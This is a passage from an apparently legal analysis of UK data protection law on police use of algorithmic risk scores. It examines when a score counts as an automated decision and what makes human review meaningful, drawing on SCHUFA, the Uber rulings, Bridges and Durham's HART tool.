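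Binns and Veale's first complication is that a system with plenty of human input overall may still be fully automated for some people. In the invented model from earlier, 1,000 of 10,000 people score above the 50% cut-off. If officers consider the other 9,000 individually, the force can truthfully report that a human considered 90% of cases, even though software alone turned away the remaining 1,000. The Act's wording suggests that those 1,000 cases should be assessed separately, because it defines a significant decision "in relation to a data subject".

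**A score can determine which files a human sees.** Suppose the force receives 300 referrals to the programme each week and has staff to read 100. Software ranks them, the staff read the top 100, and the rest go forward for charging in the usual way. Lewis is ranked 101st. Nobody has refused him a place, and he might have got one if fewer people had been arrested that week.

The narrower reading fits this case poorly, because the next human decision is the prosecutor's decision whether to charge him, and no human ever decides about the programme. On the SCHUFA reading the ranking is the decision, which fits what happened to him far better. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell in 2022, also saw a danger that largely invisible sorting at an early stage can deprive people of human judgement and of an effective way to contest the result. Sorting can matter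 even when someone reads every file. Public Law Project's *Explaining algorithms and automation* (2019) cites UK visa processing to show that an automated first stage can determine which staff assess a case, and so the quality of judgement it receives.

Other systems, such as the Dutch government's SyRI, pick people out for more attention. SyRI searched linked records for signs of welfare fraud and produced risk reports on individuals. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a Dutch court found that submitting a report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. The court left open whether this was automated decision-making, but considered the effect when deciding whether the system breached the right to private life. By that reasoning, a police flag could have a "similarly significant adverse effect" under section 50A before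 any officer acts on it.

Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect must actually happen or only be possible. Section 50A refers to a decision that "produces" an adverse legal effect or "has" a similarly significant one, which suggests that a high score nobody uses is not a significant decision. But a force may not know in advance whose scores will have such effects. The ICO draft advises organisations that cannot reliably tell who will be affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

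**A score in a report beside other evidence.** If Lewis is convicted, his pre-sentence report will contain predictive scores next to the probation officer's account of his offence and circumstances. On the narrower reading, the scores are evidence. They would usually be evidence under SCHUFA too, because the sentence also depends on the seriousness of the offence and the national guidelines, and it would be hard to show that a score determined it.

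An automated decision may still have been made at an earlier stage. Suppose a high score disqualifies Lewis from a rehabilitation course, so the probation officer does not propose it and the judge never considers it. The judge chooses the sentence, but from fewer options. Binns and Veale call this foreclosing later outcomes, and they warn that focusing on the final step draws attention away from it. Lewis would do better to challenge the rule that disqualified him from the course than to argue that software chose his sentence.

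### If a UK court followed SCHUFA

Only human involvement in producing the score would then count. Under the ICO draft, neither designing a system nor merely entering data makes a decision human, so a clerk who types in Lewis's age and convictions would not be enough. A probation officer who completes an OASys assessment has a better claim, because the assessment includes the officer's own judgements about matters such as drug misuse. The custody officer's use of the finished score would matter only indirectly, as evidence of whether the score determines what happens. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that, under EU law after SCHUFA, an organisation can comply with the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still be making an automated decision.

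If the score had a significant adverse effect on him, Lewis would have rights over the score as well as the refusal. He could make representations about it, such as that the force had counted someone else's conviction as his, and ask for a human to intervene. The force would have to let him do both even if a contractor ran the model, because section 50C covers decisions taken "by or on behalf of a controller".

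The consequences would be greater for scores that use health data. At present a force can avoid the ban in section 50B by meaningfully involving an officer before anyone acts on the score. If the calculation were itself the decision, the officer's involvement would come too late, and the ban would apply unless one of the section's exceptions covered the calculation.

The main objection is that this would bring most decision-support tools under the rules. Police forces buy risk scores for officers to use, so a tool that works as intended will influence decisions. High rates of agreement between officers and the score can also mislead. Suppose officers would have refused 90 of 100 high-risk suspects without any score, and refuse 95 with it. The score changed five outcomes, but a court that saw only the 95 refusals might conclude that it determined them all. To measure the score's effect, the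 force would need data on similar cases decided without it, which few forces are likely to have.

The objection is stronger against the ICO's "may influence" wording than against SCHUFA, which requires the score to play a determining role. Since SCHUFA, European courts have not treated every score as a decision. Shoosmiths report a recent Austrian ruling in which several controls counted against a finding of solely automated processing. These included training advisers to assess cases independently and routine human scrutiny of results.

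Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. For Part 3, the most defensible view is probably that a score is the decision when it stops a person's case from reaching a human who could decide otherwise, as with the fixed cut-off and the unread files. It is evidence when a human receives the case and weighs the score with everything else. The officer who has Lewis's file can overrule the score but hardly ever does. Whether that officer's refusals are human decisions depends on what makes human involvement meaningful.

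## What makes human involvement meaningful?

Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires a police officer's part in a decision to be meaningful, and the only factor it specifies for judging this is how far the decision relied on profiling. It sets no minimum review time, level of training or list of documents the officer must read. Unless ministers define "meaningful" in regulations, forces have to interpret it using the ICO's guidance and European decisions about token reviews, the best known of which concern Uber drivers.

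### The ICO's guidance for the police

The ICO's page on automated decisions for law enforcement bodies covers human review in two sentences. A force must look closely at the decision and "all the available input and output data", and a token review is not enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The requirement to consider all the input and output data is demanding if taken literally. A Durham custody officer would have had to look at all 34 of HART's predictors as well as the result. An officer who sees only the words "high risk" on a screen has considered only the output data.

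The page is also out of date. In July 2026, more than five months after the new sections took effect, it still described the old ban and the old one-month deadline for asking a force to reconsider, with a notice that the guidance was under review. It also described solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That may be true of decisions made without any human involvement, but it is much less safe to assume now that a rubber-stamped decision can count as solely automated.

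The ICO's two sentences on human review probably still apply, because they never depended on the wording that Parliament repealed. They explain what counts as "human intervention", a phrase that section 50C still uses for the review a person can request after an automated decision. A force that offered Lewis a token review at that stage would be ignoring the only guidance the ICO has written for forces on this.

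### Does the new draft apply to police forces?

The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance on the UK GDPR contains a much fuller test. The introduction to the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), calls the rules in Part 3 "similar" and refers law enforcement bodies to their separate ICO guide, which contains the out-of-date page.

There is a strong case for applying the draft's test to the police anyway. Both regimes use the phrase "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament added both provisions through the same section of an Act, and courts normally presume that a phrase has one meaning throughout an Act. It would also be odd if the law required closer human attention when an employer warns an employee about lateness than when the police refuse a suspect an alternative to prosecution.

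Time pressure in custody is relevant to how long a review should take, but it does not explain why the reviewer should need less authority or less information. The draft's examples come from banks, employers and online games, which can usually take their time, while a custody officer has people in cells and a legal limit on how long they can stay there. Part 3 sometimes allows human reconsideration after the event, but that exemption applies only to decisions that are already solely automated. It does not reduce the human involvement needed for a decision to fall outside that category.

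The draft is not binding, even on the organisations it covers. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May, and in August Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). It does not seem to have appeared. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM [automated decision-making] guidance products" among its next steps.

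Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will matter more to the police. According to Arnold & Porter, the regulations define automated decisions by reference to section 50C as well as the UK GDPR, so the code should cover Part 3. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant. The law firm expected it in 2027, and the ICO was still collecting evidence for it this autumn. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that responses to a consultation on AI agents will feed into the code.

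### The five criteria

The ICO draft lists five things that a human "should" do or have. The verb may matter because, as Rijo notes, the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. An officer who fell short on one criterion might therefore still be meaningfully involved, though the force would need a good explanation. The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects the human to apply the list to every decision about a person.

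**Timing and effect.** The human should review the decision when the review has an actual impact on the outcome. The draft does use "must" here, saying that the review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. In one example, a bank's software sets credit limits and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers that this lacks meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, an officer who first looked at Lewis's refusal after he had been charged would be too late.

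A reviewer can have an "actual impact" on a decision without changing the result. Otherwise, no reviewer who agreed with a computer could be meaningfully involved. In the ICO's lateness example, the HR manager gave the warning that the clocking-in data pointed towards, and the ICO accepts the manager's review as meaningful. The sensible test is whether the outcome would have been different if the review had found a good reason to change it.

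**Ability to influence the outcome.** This depends partly on practical arrangements. A sergeant may be formally free to disagree with a score, but disagreeing won't change the outcome if the software has no field for a different answer, or if the charity that runs the programme turns away anyone labelled high risk.

**Discretion and authority to alter the decision.** A civilian detention officer who tells the sergeant that a score looks wrong may influence the outcome, but has no authority over it. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has gone a little further than the ICO. In a March 2025 draft, described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. The second requirement is useful because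 every custody officer in England could have the power to overrule a score and never use it.

**Training.** The reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the guidance emphasises the reviewer more than the previous version did. For Lewis's score, the officer needs to know that the 60% describes a group of similar people, that any new conviction counts, however minor, and that the force itself chose the cut-off for "high risk". A force could teach this in an afternoon, but a system's logic is harder to teach when the model has dozens of predictors or the supplier keeps its workings secret.

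A sergeant can fail this criterion through no fault of their own, because the force is responsible for training. This is reasonable in a law that places the duties on the chief constable as controller, but it means that a careful review by an untrained officer may not count as meaningful.

**Attention to the relevant data.** The human should consider the relevant data and other factors behind "the decision". The police page's wording is stricter, covering all the data. Both versions require the officer to examine the data behind the score. If the model counted a conviction belonging to another man called Lewis, an officer who saw only the label could not notice the error.

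The criterion has a gap if "the decision" means the score, because an officer who re-examined only Lewis's age and convictions would probably reach the same result as the model. The human's main contribution is information the model never had, such as the victim's wishes or what Lewis said in interview. "The decision" is better read as the refusal of a place, which should rest on that information too.

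### Spot checks, records and profiling

The ICO says occasional spot checks do not meet the test, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If an inspector reads one refusal in 20, the other 19 people still get no human review, however good the inspector is. Spot checks may still be worth doing for quality control.

Organisations can fall short of meaningful human involvement without realising it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and Keystone Law (2026) quotes its finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" in recruitment. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* adds that the human review employers claimed to carry out was often inconsistent or superficial. The sample was small and none of this concerned policing. Still, sifting job applications is not very different from sifting suspects, and employers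 usually do it under less time pressure than police forces.

The draft also advises organisations to record how the human was involved. A tick beside "risk score considered" would be a poor record, because an officer can tick it without considering the score. Police forces can also use their logs as evidence, since section 62 of the 2018 Act requires them to record when someone consults personal data on an automated system and, as far as possible, who it was. If the log shows that a sergeant opened the score but not the file, the force will find it hard to argue that he weighed the two together.

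The ICO's reason for the duty to consider profiling is that profiling is often complex and reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the result. The more a refusal depends on a score, the more the force should be able to show that the officer was able to question the score.

### What counts as a token review in Europe

The idea of a token review comes from guidelines on automated decisions published in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that became the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the guidelines, a decision counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the advice similarly, saying that staff should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply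 it. The ICO's police page draws heavily on the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the UK, but the ICO's *Guide to Law Enforcement Processing* (2019) describes EDPB guidelines as a useful reference.

Under the guidelines, the problem is routine agreement by someone who has no influence. "Routinely" should not be read as a limit on how often an officer may agree with a score, because a good officer will often agree with a good model's scores. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely at what the officer does.

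In the Uber case that Viscount Colville described to the Lords, two courts differed sharply over the same review process. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated a driver's account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* explains that the district court accepted Uber's description and found meaningful human intervention.

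The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Nobody from Uber had been in personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court report that the court rejected, on the facts, Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop" because it found their reviews little more than symbolic. The decisions were therefore solely automated.

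Uber's written process was stronger than most custody procedures, which rely on one sergeant, because it required two people to agree and gave them protocols to follow. This was not enough, because Uber could not show that the staff had made a real difference. A force that answered a complaint from Lewis by producing its policy on human review could have the same problem.

The appeal ruling is a limited guide to Part 3. It applied the EU GDPR and depended on Uber's evidence, and the drivers sought, and largely obtained, information about how Uber had reached its decisions rather than a general definition of human review. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold relevant explanations, and that Uber was later ordered to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

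On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists calculating "fraud probability scores" among the steps that the court treated as automated decisions across the cases. The rulings came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of deactivations, made between 2018 and 2022. The regulator's summary of the decision appears in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers if it flagged them for possible fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The AP counted the suspensions as well as the permanent removals, because drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended.

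Despite its size, the fine offers little guidance on token reviews. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, says the AP based its finding on "the complete absence of human intervention", so the AP had no review to assess. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber disputes the finding and maintains that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations. If the court accepts that on appeal, it may have to decide whether the human did enough.

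These decisions do not suggest that the police should stop using scores to direct their attention. In advice from October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies could, without specific legislation, use software to select cases by risk for staff to assess with meaningful human intervention. Those bodies must first have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination. This is a reasonable model for a custody suite, provided that staff actually assess the cases.

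### Three sergeants

Suppose three sergeants in Lewis's force each receive his "high risk" score and must decide whether to offer him a place on the programme. All three have had the same adequate training and can see the score's two predictors in the system. Refusing him the place is serious enough to count as a significant decision.

Sergeant Allen sees the label and signs the refusal in ten seconds without reading the file. Sergeant Brown spends 20 minutes on the file, checks the convictions, reads the interview notes and the victim's statement, and decides that the programme is not suitable. Sergeant Clarke reads the same material and disagrees with the score because three of the four convictions date from when Lewis was 16. Under force policy, she needs an inspector's approval to depart from the score.

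| ICO point | Allen signs in seconds | Brown reads and agrees | Clarke disagrees but needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and effect | Fails: in time, but his review could not have changed anything | Passes | Arguable: depends on what the inspector does |
| Ability to influence | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the inspector listens |
| Authority to alter | Passes | Passes | Fails alone; the inspector has it |
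| Training | Passes | Passes | Passes; the inspector needs it too |
| Relevant data | Fails | Passes | Passes; the inspector may not |
| Review of each case | Fails: he signs each one but reviews none | Passes | Passes |
| Record | A signature | Reasons specific to Lewis | Her reasons, and ideally the inspector's |
| Reliance on profiling | Almost total | Partial | Almost total if the score prevails by default |
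| **Result** | **Fails** | **Probably passes** | **Arguable** |

Allen meets three of the five criteria because he has the power to accept or refuse, he can use it, and he has attended the training course. An auditor who looked only at the force's policies and training records would find nothing wrong with his decisions. He fails because of how he handled the case, and Uber's staff fell short in the same way.

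Ten seconds at the screen might have been enough if Allen had already booked Lewis in that evening, read his record and spoken to the investigating officer. The force would then have to prove that he had done this work earlier.

Brown's refusal has the same result for Lewis as Allen's, but it is a human decision on any sensible reading of the draft. The main doubt is whether the score influenced how Brown read the file. Someone who has just seen "high risk" may notice the convictions and overlook the new job. The draft does not require officers to form a view before seeing the score, though a force could easily introduce that rule. Without it, the best evidence for Brown is a note of why the programme was wrong for Lewis in particular, including anything that counted in Lewis's favour.

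Clarke's case is the hardest because each officer meets only part of the test. She knows the file but cannot change the outcome, while the inspector can change it but may know nothing about Lewis. The ICO's list describes what "a human" should do, which suggests that one person should meet all the criteria. An inspector who reads the file before refusing the place does meet them, so the refusal is a human decision even though Clarke disagreed with it. If the inspector only glances at the score before refusing, the decision is probably still solely automated, despite the involvement of two officers. A court might also accept a refusal by an inspector who relied on a proper briefing from Clarke without rereading everything.

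The result is clearer if Clarke never asks the inspector for approval. The inspector may be at another station or take three hours to answer, and Clarke may let the refusal stand because she has other prisoners to deal with. The score has then determined the outcome against the judgement of the only person who read the file. The policy makes this more likely because Clarke can accept the score on her own but needs permission to depart from it. Requiring approval for both would at least remove the incentive to accept it.

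The policy would have a further problem for detention decisions, because PACE gives those decisions to the custody officer. If a more senior officer gives directions that conflict with the custody officer's decision, the custody officer must refer the matter to a superintendent. A force has much more freedom to set its own rules for a voluntary programme.

Section 50C requires the force to give Lewis safeguards, including a chance to contest the refusal, if Sergeant Allen was on duty but not if Sergeant Brown was. A force that cannot tell whether its officers handle scores like Allen or like Brown would be safest giving these safeguards to everyone it refuses because of a high score.

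## Can someone meaningfully review a score they cannot question?

Sergeants Allen, Brown and Clarke could all see the two predictors behind Lewis's score, and their force had taught them what the score meant. An officer elsewhere might see only the words "high risk". That officer could still read the file and listen to Lewis, but could not find out why the computer gave him that rating or whether the rating was the result of an error. Some obstacles to questioning a score are much easier to remove than others.

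### Secret, complex or out of reach

According to Yeung and Harkens, the Metropolitan Police said what kinds of information fed a person's harm score in its Gangs Violence Matrix, including past violence, recent intelligence about weapons and the judgement of a local intelligence manager. The force did not publish how much each one counted. An officer who knew no more than the public could not have told whether a red rating came from a conviction for stabbing or mostly from a colleague's opinion.

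A force can disclose how a tool it built itself works, and it can make disclosure a condition of buying one. Its position is weaker if it has already signed a contract without that condition. Disclosure to the force in confidence would be enough for an officer's review.

The problem with HART was instead its complexity. Yeung and Harkens note that the public knows an unusual amount about it, because Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice, published her master's thesis on it. But HART was a random forest, which puts each case through many decision trees and combines their outputs. A sergeant could have had a printout of every tree and still been unable to say why Lewis was high risk. Durham would have needed a simpler model, perhaps a less accurate one, or an extra tool to explain individual results. Such a tool might show that Lewis would have been moderate risk with one fewer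 conviction.

An officer may be unable to examine a score even when its formula is simple and published. The model behind Lewis's score has only two predictors, but that is little help to a sergeant who has ten other people in the cells, cannot open the screen that shows the inputs, or never had the training that the ICO draft expects. More staff time, better software and a training course would fix these problems. The force controls all three, so it will struggle to justify going without them.

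If a supplier discloses a secret model that turns out to be a random forest, officers gain little until someone can explain its results. Even then, the explanation is no use to an officer who has only ten seconds to read it.

### The argument against deference

An officer who simply follows a score like this arguably fails the test in section 50A, however conscientious the officer is. The argument has three premises:

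1. A review is meaningful only if it could change the outcome for a reason.
2. A reviewer has a reason to depart from a score only if they know what it rests on or how often it is wrong.
3. A reviewer who knows neither can only accept the score or ignore it.

If all three are true, an officer who accepts the score has not reviewed it, because nothing the officer knew could have led to a different answer.

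A meaningful review almost certainly needs reasons. A sergeant who overruled scores at random would affect outcomes, but that would not be meaningful involvement. There is also some support for the view that reviewers need to understand the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, seven of which called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined the term precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider everything else that is relevant. Most of the seven were guidance, so they are better evidence of how regulators use the word than of what Parliament meant by it.

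The second premise is the weakest. Suppose Lewis has broken his leg and will be in plaster for three months. An officer who knows nothing about the model still has a good reason to think Lewis is less likely to commit a burglary in that time. That reason comes from the facts of the case, and the officer can act on it without finding a fault in the score.

The third premise also allows Brown to comply with the Act by putting an unexplained score aside and deciding from the file, because a human has then made the decision. The argument counts against accepting a score that nobody can question, but not against showing one to the officer. A force might try to use this by claiming that its officer would have refused Lewis anyway, but it would need notes to prove it, especially as Green cites many studies in which people deferred to automated advice.

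### Experts and laboratory tests

On the opposing reading, the officer need only weigh the score against independent evidence. Section 50A concerns human involvement in taking the decision, and people often base decisions on results they could not reproduce. A magistrate who hears that a powder tested positive for cocaine does not need to understand the chemistry. She considers the result alongside where the police found the powder and what the defendant said about it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Loomis*, where it let judges use a commercial risk score as long as they kept their discretion.

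The comparison with expert evidence is of limited help to police forces, because courts expect experts' conclusions to be open to challenge. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court endorsed the rule that experts must give the judge the means to test their conclusions, and that a bare assertion carries little weight. Under the practice directions for criminal courts in England and Wales, judges should consider the quality of an expert's data and the margin of uncertainty in any test. The defence can cross-examine the expert or call its own. A magistrate can rely on chemistry she does not understand partly because others have had the chance to challenge it.

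Nobody in a custody suite can question a score as they would a person. The Post Office scandal showed the harm that can result when people trust a computer's output without testing it. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, often based on figures from the faulty Horizon computer system. The defendants had no practical way to disprove those figures.

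A laboratory test also reports a fact about the present, and a second laboratory can repeat it on the same powder. A reoffending score is a forecast for the next two years, so no officer can check tonight whether it is right about Lewis. Evidence such as a new job or a supportive family can give the officer other grounds for a forecast, but it cannot show that the score is wrong.

The opposing reading still holds where those other grounds are substantial. Brown had read the whole file and could have reached a sensible view without any score. But the reading fails where the officer has nothing else that bears on reoffending, because the officer then has nothing to weigh the score against and is in effect accepting it.

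### Are error rates enough?

A middle position is that an officer who knows how often a score is wrong does not need an explanation of the individual result. This position appeals in practice because a force can test even a secret or very complex model by comparing its predictions with what happened, and can teach officers the results in a few minutes.

In the invented model, 40 of every 100 people labelled high risk are not convicted again within two years. An officer who knows this will not treat the label as a certainty, which is an improvement. But the figure is the same for everyone with the label. To justify treating Lewis differently from the rest, the officer needs facts about him that the model did not use.

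The officer also has to know which facts the model left out. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in Lewis's group had steady jobs, and that 60 of them, or 30%, were convicted again. Of the 800 without steady jobs, 540 were, or 67.5%. If Lewis has a steady job, 30% is a better estimate for him than 60%, because the model did not use employment. If a different model had included his job and still produced a score of 60%, lowering the score because of his job would count it twice. The officer will rarely have figures this neat, but needs a list of what went into the score to make the right kind of adjustment.

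An error rate also depends on what the developers counted as an error. Yeung and Harkens point out that HART's developers said it predicted whether someone would commit an offence, although they built it from arrest data. Police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Yeung and Harkens would call HART an arrest predictor, and they argue that the police could not lawfully hold someone before trial solely because a tool predicted another arrest, since officials must ignore legally irrelevant matters when making decisions. A sergeant who knew HART's error rate but didn't know that it predicted arrests rather than offences could have been badly misled.

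If a tool had proved more accurate than sergeants over thousands of cases, it could be rational to follow its scores. But that would be a reason to follow them in every case, whatever is in the file, which is an argument for removing the sergeant. Part 3 now allows that for a score like Lewis's, with safeguards. The force should not be able to avoid those safeguards by keeping a sergeant to agree with the score.

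An officer can therefore question a score without knowing how the model weighted each factor. But the officer needs to know what the score predicts and what information went into it, not only how often it is wrong.

### The European Court on opaque systems

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) provides the best judicial support for the argument against deference. In that case, a Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger records. The directive lets officials screen those records against "pre-determined" criteria, provided they check each match themselves.

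The court held that the word "pre-determined" ruled out machine-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It added that such systems were liable to make the officials' checks "redundant". People flagged by the program might also lose their right to an effective remedy in court, because it might be impossible to understand why they had been flagged. The court came close to saying that people cannot properly check a result if they cannot find out the reason for it.

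The court also said that a proper check requires clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is a genuine suspect and whether the system is discriminating, and that officials must document their reviews. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily see them at that stage, and a court that later reviews the decision must be able to examine both. A custody procedure that consisted of a "high risk" label and a sergeant's discretion would fall well short of this standard.

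Part 3 does not contain the word "pre-determined", and the court was discussing systems that alter themselves. A model that stays fixed after training seems to fall outside the ban, even if nobody can understand how it works, but the court's concern about opacity applies equally to it. Verfassungsblog (2023) called the exact scope of the ban debatable, but said more confidently that the court insisted on meaningful human intervention. It described this as a general principle already present in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the source of the old section 49.

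The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

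An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, among other things. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step was a sufficient explanation. It said the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", even if the system was complex. It suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

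This right belongs to the person affected, not to the reviewer, but the court recognised it because people cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand. An officer who hears Lewis's challenge surely needs to understand the score at least as well as Lewis does. The ruling also makes it harder for a force to say that its model is too complicated to explain, because the court had a fairly modest explanation in mind.

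The case is harder to apply under Part 3 of the 2018 Act. The court was interpreting a GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and section 45, which gives people access to their data, has no equivalent phrase.

### The human failsafe in Bridges

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the cameras scanned around 500,000 faces, and software compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged this in court. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 because it had never considered whether the software might make more mistakes with women or people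 from ethnic minorities.

The High Court rejected this, partly because the police acted on a match only after an officer had looked at it and agreed with it. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) held that this "human failsafe" did not satisfy the equality duty. The duty governs how an authority considers the effects of its policies, so a check on individual results was not relevant to it. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why juries in criminal trials hear warnings about identification evidence. Checking matches also did not give the force the information about possible bias that Bridges said it lacked.

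An officer who looks at one match or risk score may catch an error in that case, but cannot see that the tool makes more errors with one group than another, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Better training for custody sergeants would not change that.

The force did have some figures from a police constable, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were wrong. The error rate was 66% for men and 82% for women. He saw no evidence of bias, and noted that many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces had very generic features. The court did not accept this as an answer, because the system had deleted the data of nearly everyone who passed without triggering an alert, so nobody knew how many women or people from ethnic minorities it had scanned. Relying on a single error rate is also risky, because the overall rate of 72% hides the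 gap between men and women.

The software's maker would not release full details of the faces it had used to train the system because they were commercially sensitive. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that it did not enable a public authority to meet its own duty. The force should have taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased. There was no clear evidence that it was biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the ruling as guidance on what public bodies must do to find and address algorithmic discrimination.

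*Bridges* did not decide what makes human involvement meaningful in an individual case. Brown's involvement in refusing Lewis a place can be meaningful even if the force has breached the equality duty by never testing the score for bias. Thorough testing, in turn, does not make Allen's involvement meaningful under section 50A if Allen signs without reading the file.

### What binds a UK court?

*Bridges* binds the High Court and the courts below it on the equality duty, but it is only persuasive on section 50A. The two CJEU rulings came after 2020 and so, like SCHUFA, do not bind UK courts. An earlier CJEU ruling, from October 2020, also required a human to re-examine every positive result from automated analysis of phone and internet records, because such analysis always has some margin of error. Rulings from before 2021 can still bind lower courts, but only where the law has not changed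 since, and sections 50A to 50D date from 2025. There appears to be no binding authority on whether someone can meaningfully review an opaque score, so a court would have to start with the words of the Act.

Those words refer to involvement in the decision and do not mention understanding an algorithm. A force could also point out that Parliament did not adopt Lord Clement-Jones's amendment on reviewers' understanding of the data. That is weak support because the amendment concerned only the UK GDPR.

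The duty in section 50A(2) to consider how far a decision was reached by profiling also somewhat supports the force's case. The duty concerns how much of the decision came from the profile, not how well the officer understood it. A refusal based entirely on a two-predictor formula therefore seems as problematic under this subsection as one based entirely on a secret model. This fits the reading on which the main question is what else the officer took into account.

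However, the subsection includes the words "among other things", so a court can consider whether the officer was able to question the score. That will matter most when profiling accounts for nearly all of the decision. Brown could contribute by bringing other evidence to the decision. An officer with little besides the score can contribute only by testing it, so an officer who cannot test it contributes nothing.

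Section 50C(5) of the *Data Protection Act 2018* repeats the duty for cases in which an officer later reconsiders an automated decision. If the officer only runs the same model again on the same data, the second conclusion depends on profiling as much as the first did, and it would be hard to call the reconsideration meaningful.

On balance, the more natural reading of the text is that an officer may use a score without an explanation of it, provided the officer has substantial independent evidence and actually weighs it. This reading is only moderately stronger than a stricter one, because "meaningful" is vague enough for a court to demand more. The public law duty to make reasonable enquiries could also require more of the force. The textual case is much stronger against an officer who accepts a score with neither independent evidence nor the means to test it, because it is hard to see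 what "meaningful" would require if that were enough.

A force that cannot find out what its supplier's score is based on still has lawful options. It can tell officers to decide on the other evidence and give the score no weight, though it may then have little reason to pay for the score. Or it can accept that the decisions are solely automated and give people like Lewis the safeguards in section 50C, as long as the score uses no sensitive data. The force cannot be sure it meets that condition if the supplier will not tell it what data the score uses.

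## How have custody officers used algorithmic outputs?

Durham Constabulary's HART is the best-documented risk score that British custody officers have used. Its error rates are public, so we can work out what a "high" rating meant for the person who received it. There is much less information about what officers did with the ratings. How officers use the output is also a question for more recent police tools for domestic abuse and face matching.

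### How HART worked

Durham built HART with Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. A custody event is a custody officer's decision to, for example, charge, bail or release someone at the end of their first period in custody. A person arrested five times therefore appears in the data five times.

Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, explains that HART was a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree used a random selection of cases and of the 34 predictors, and cast one vote. The band with the most votes became the forecast:

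- **High:** a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence.
- **Moderate:** a new offence within two years, but not a serious one.
- **Low:** no new offence within two years.

Most of HART's predictors described the person's criminal history. Others included age, gender, the first part of the postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person. HART counted those reports regardless of their quality or truth. In 2013, people it rated low risk had fewer than two reports on average, while those it rated high risk had about 71.

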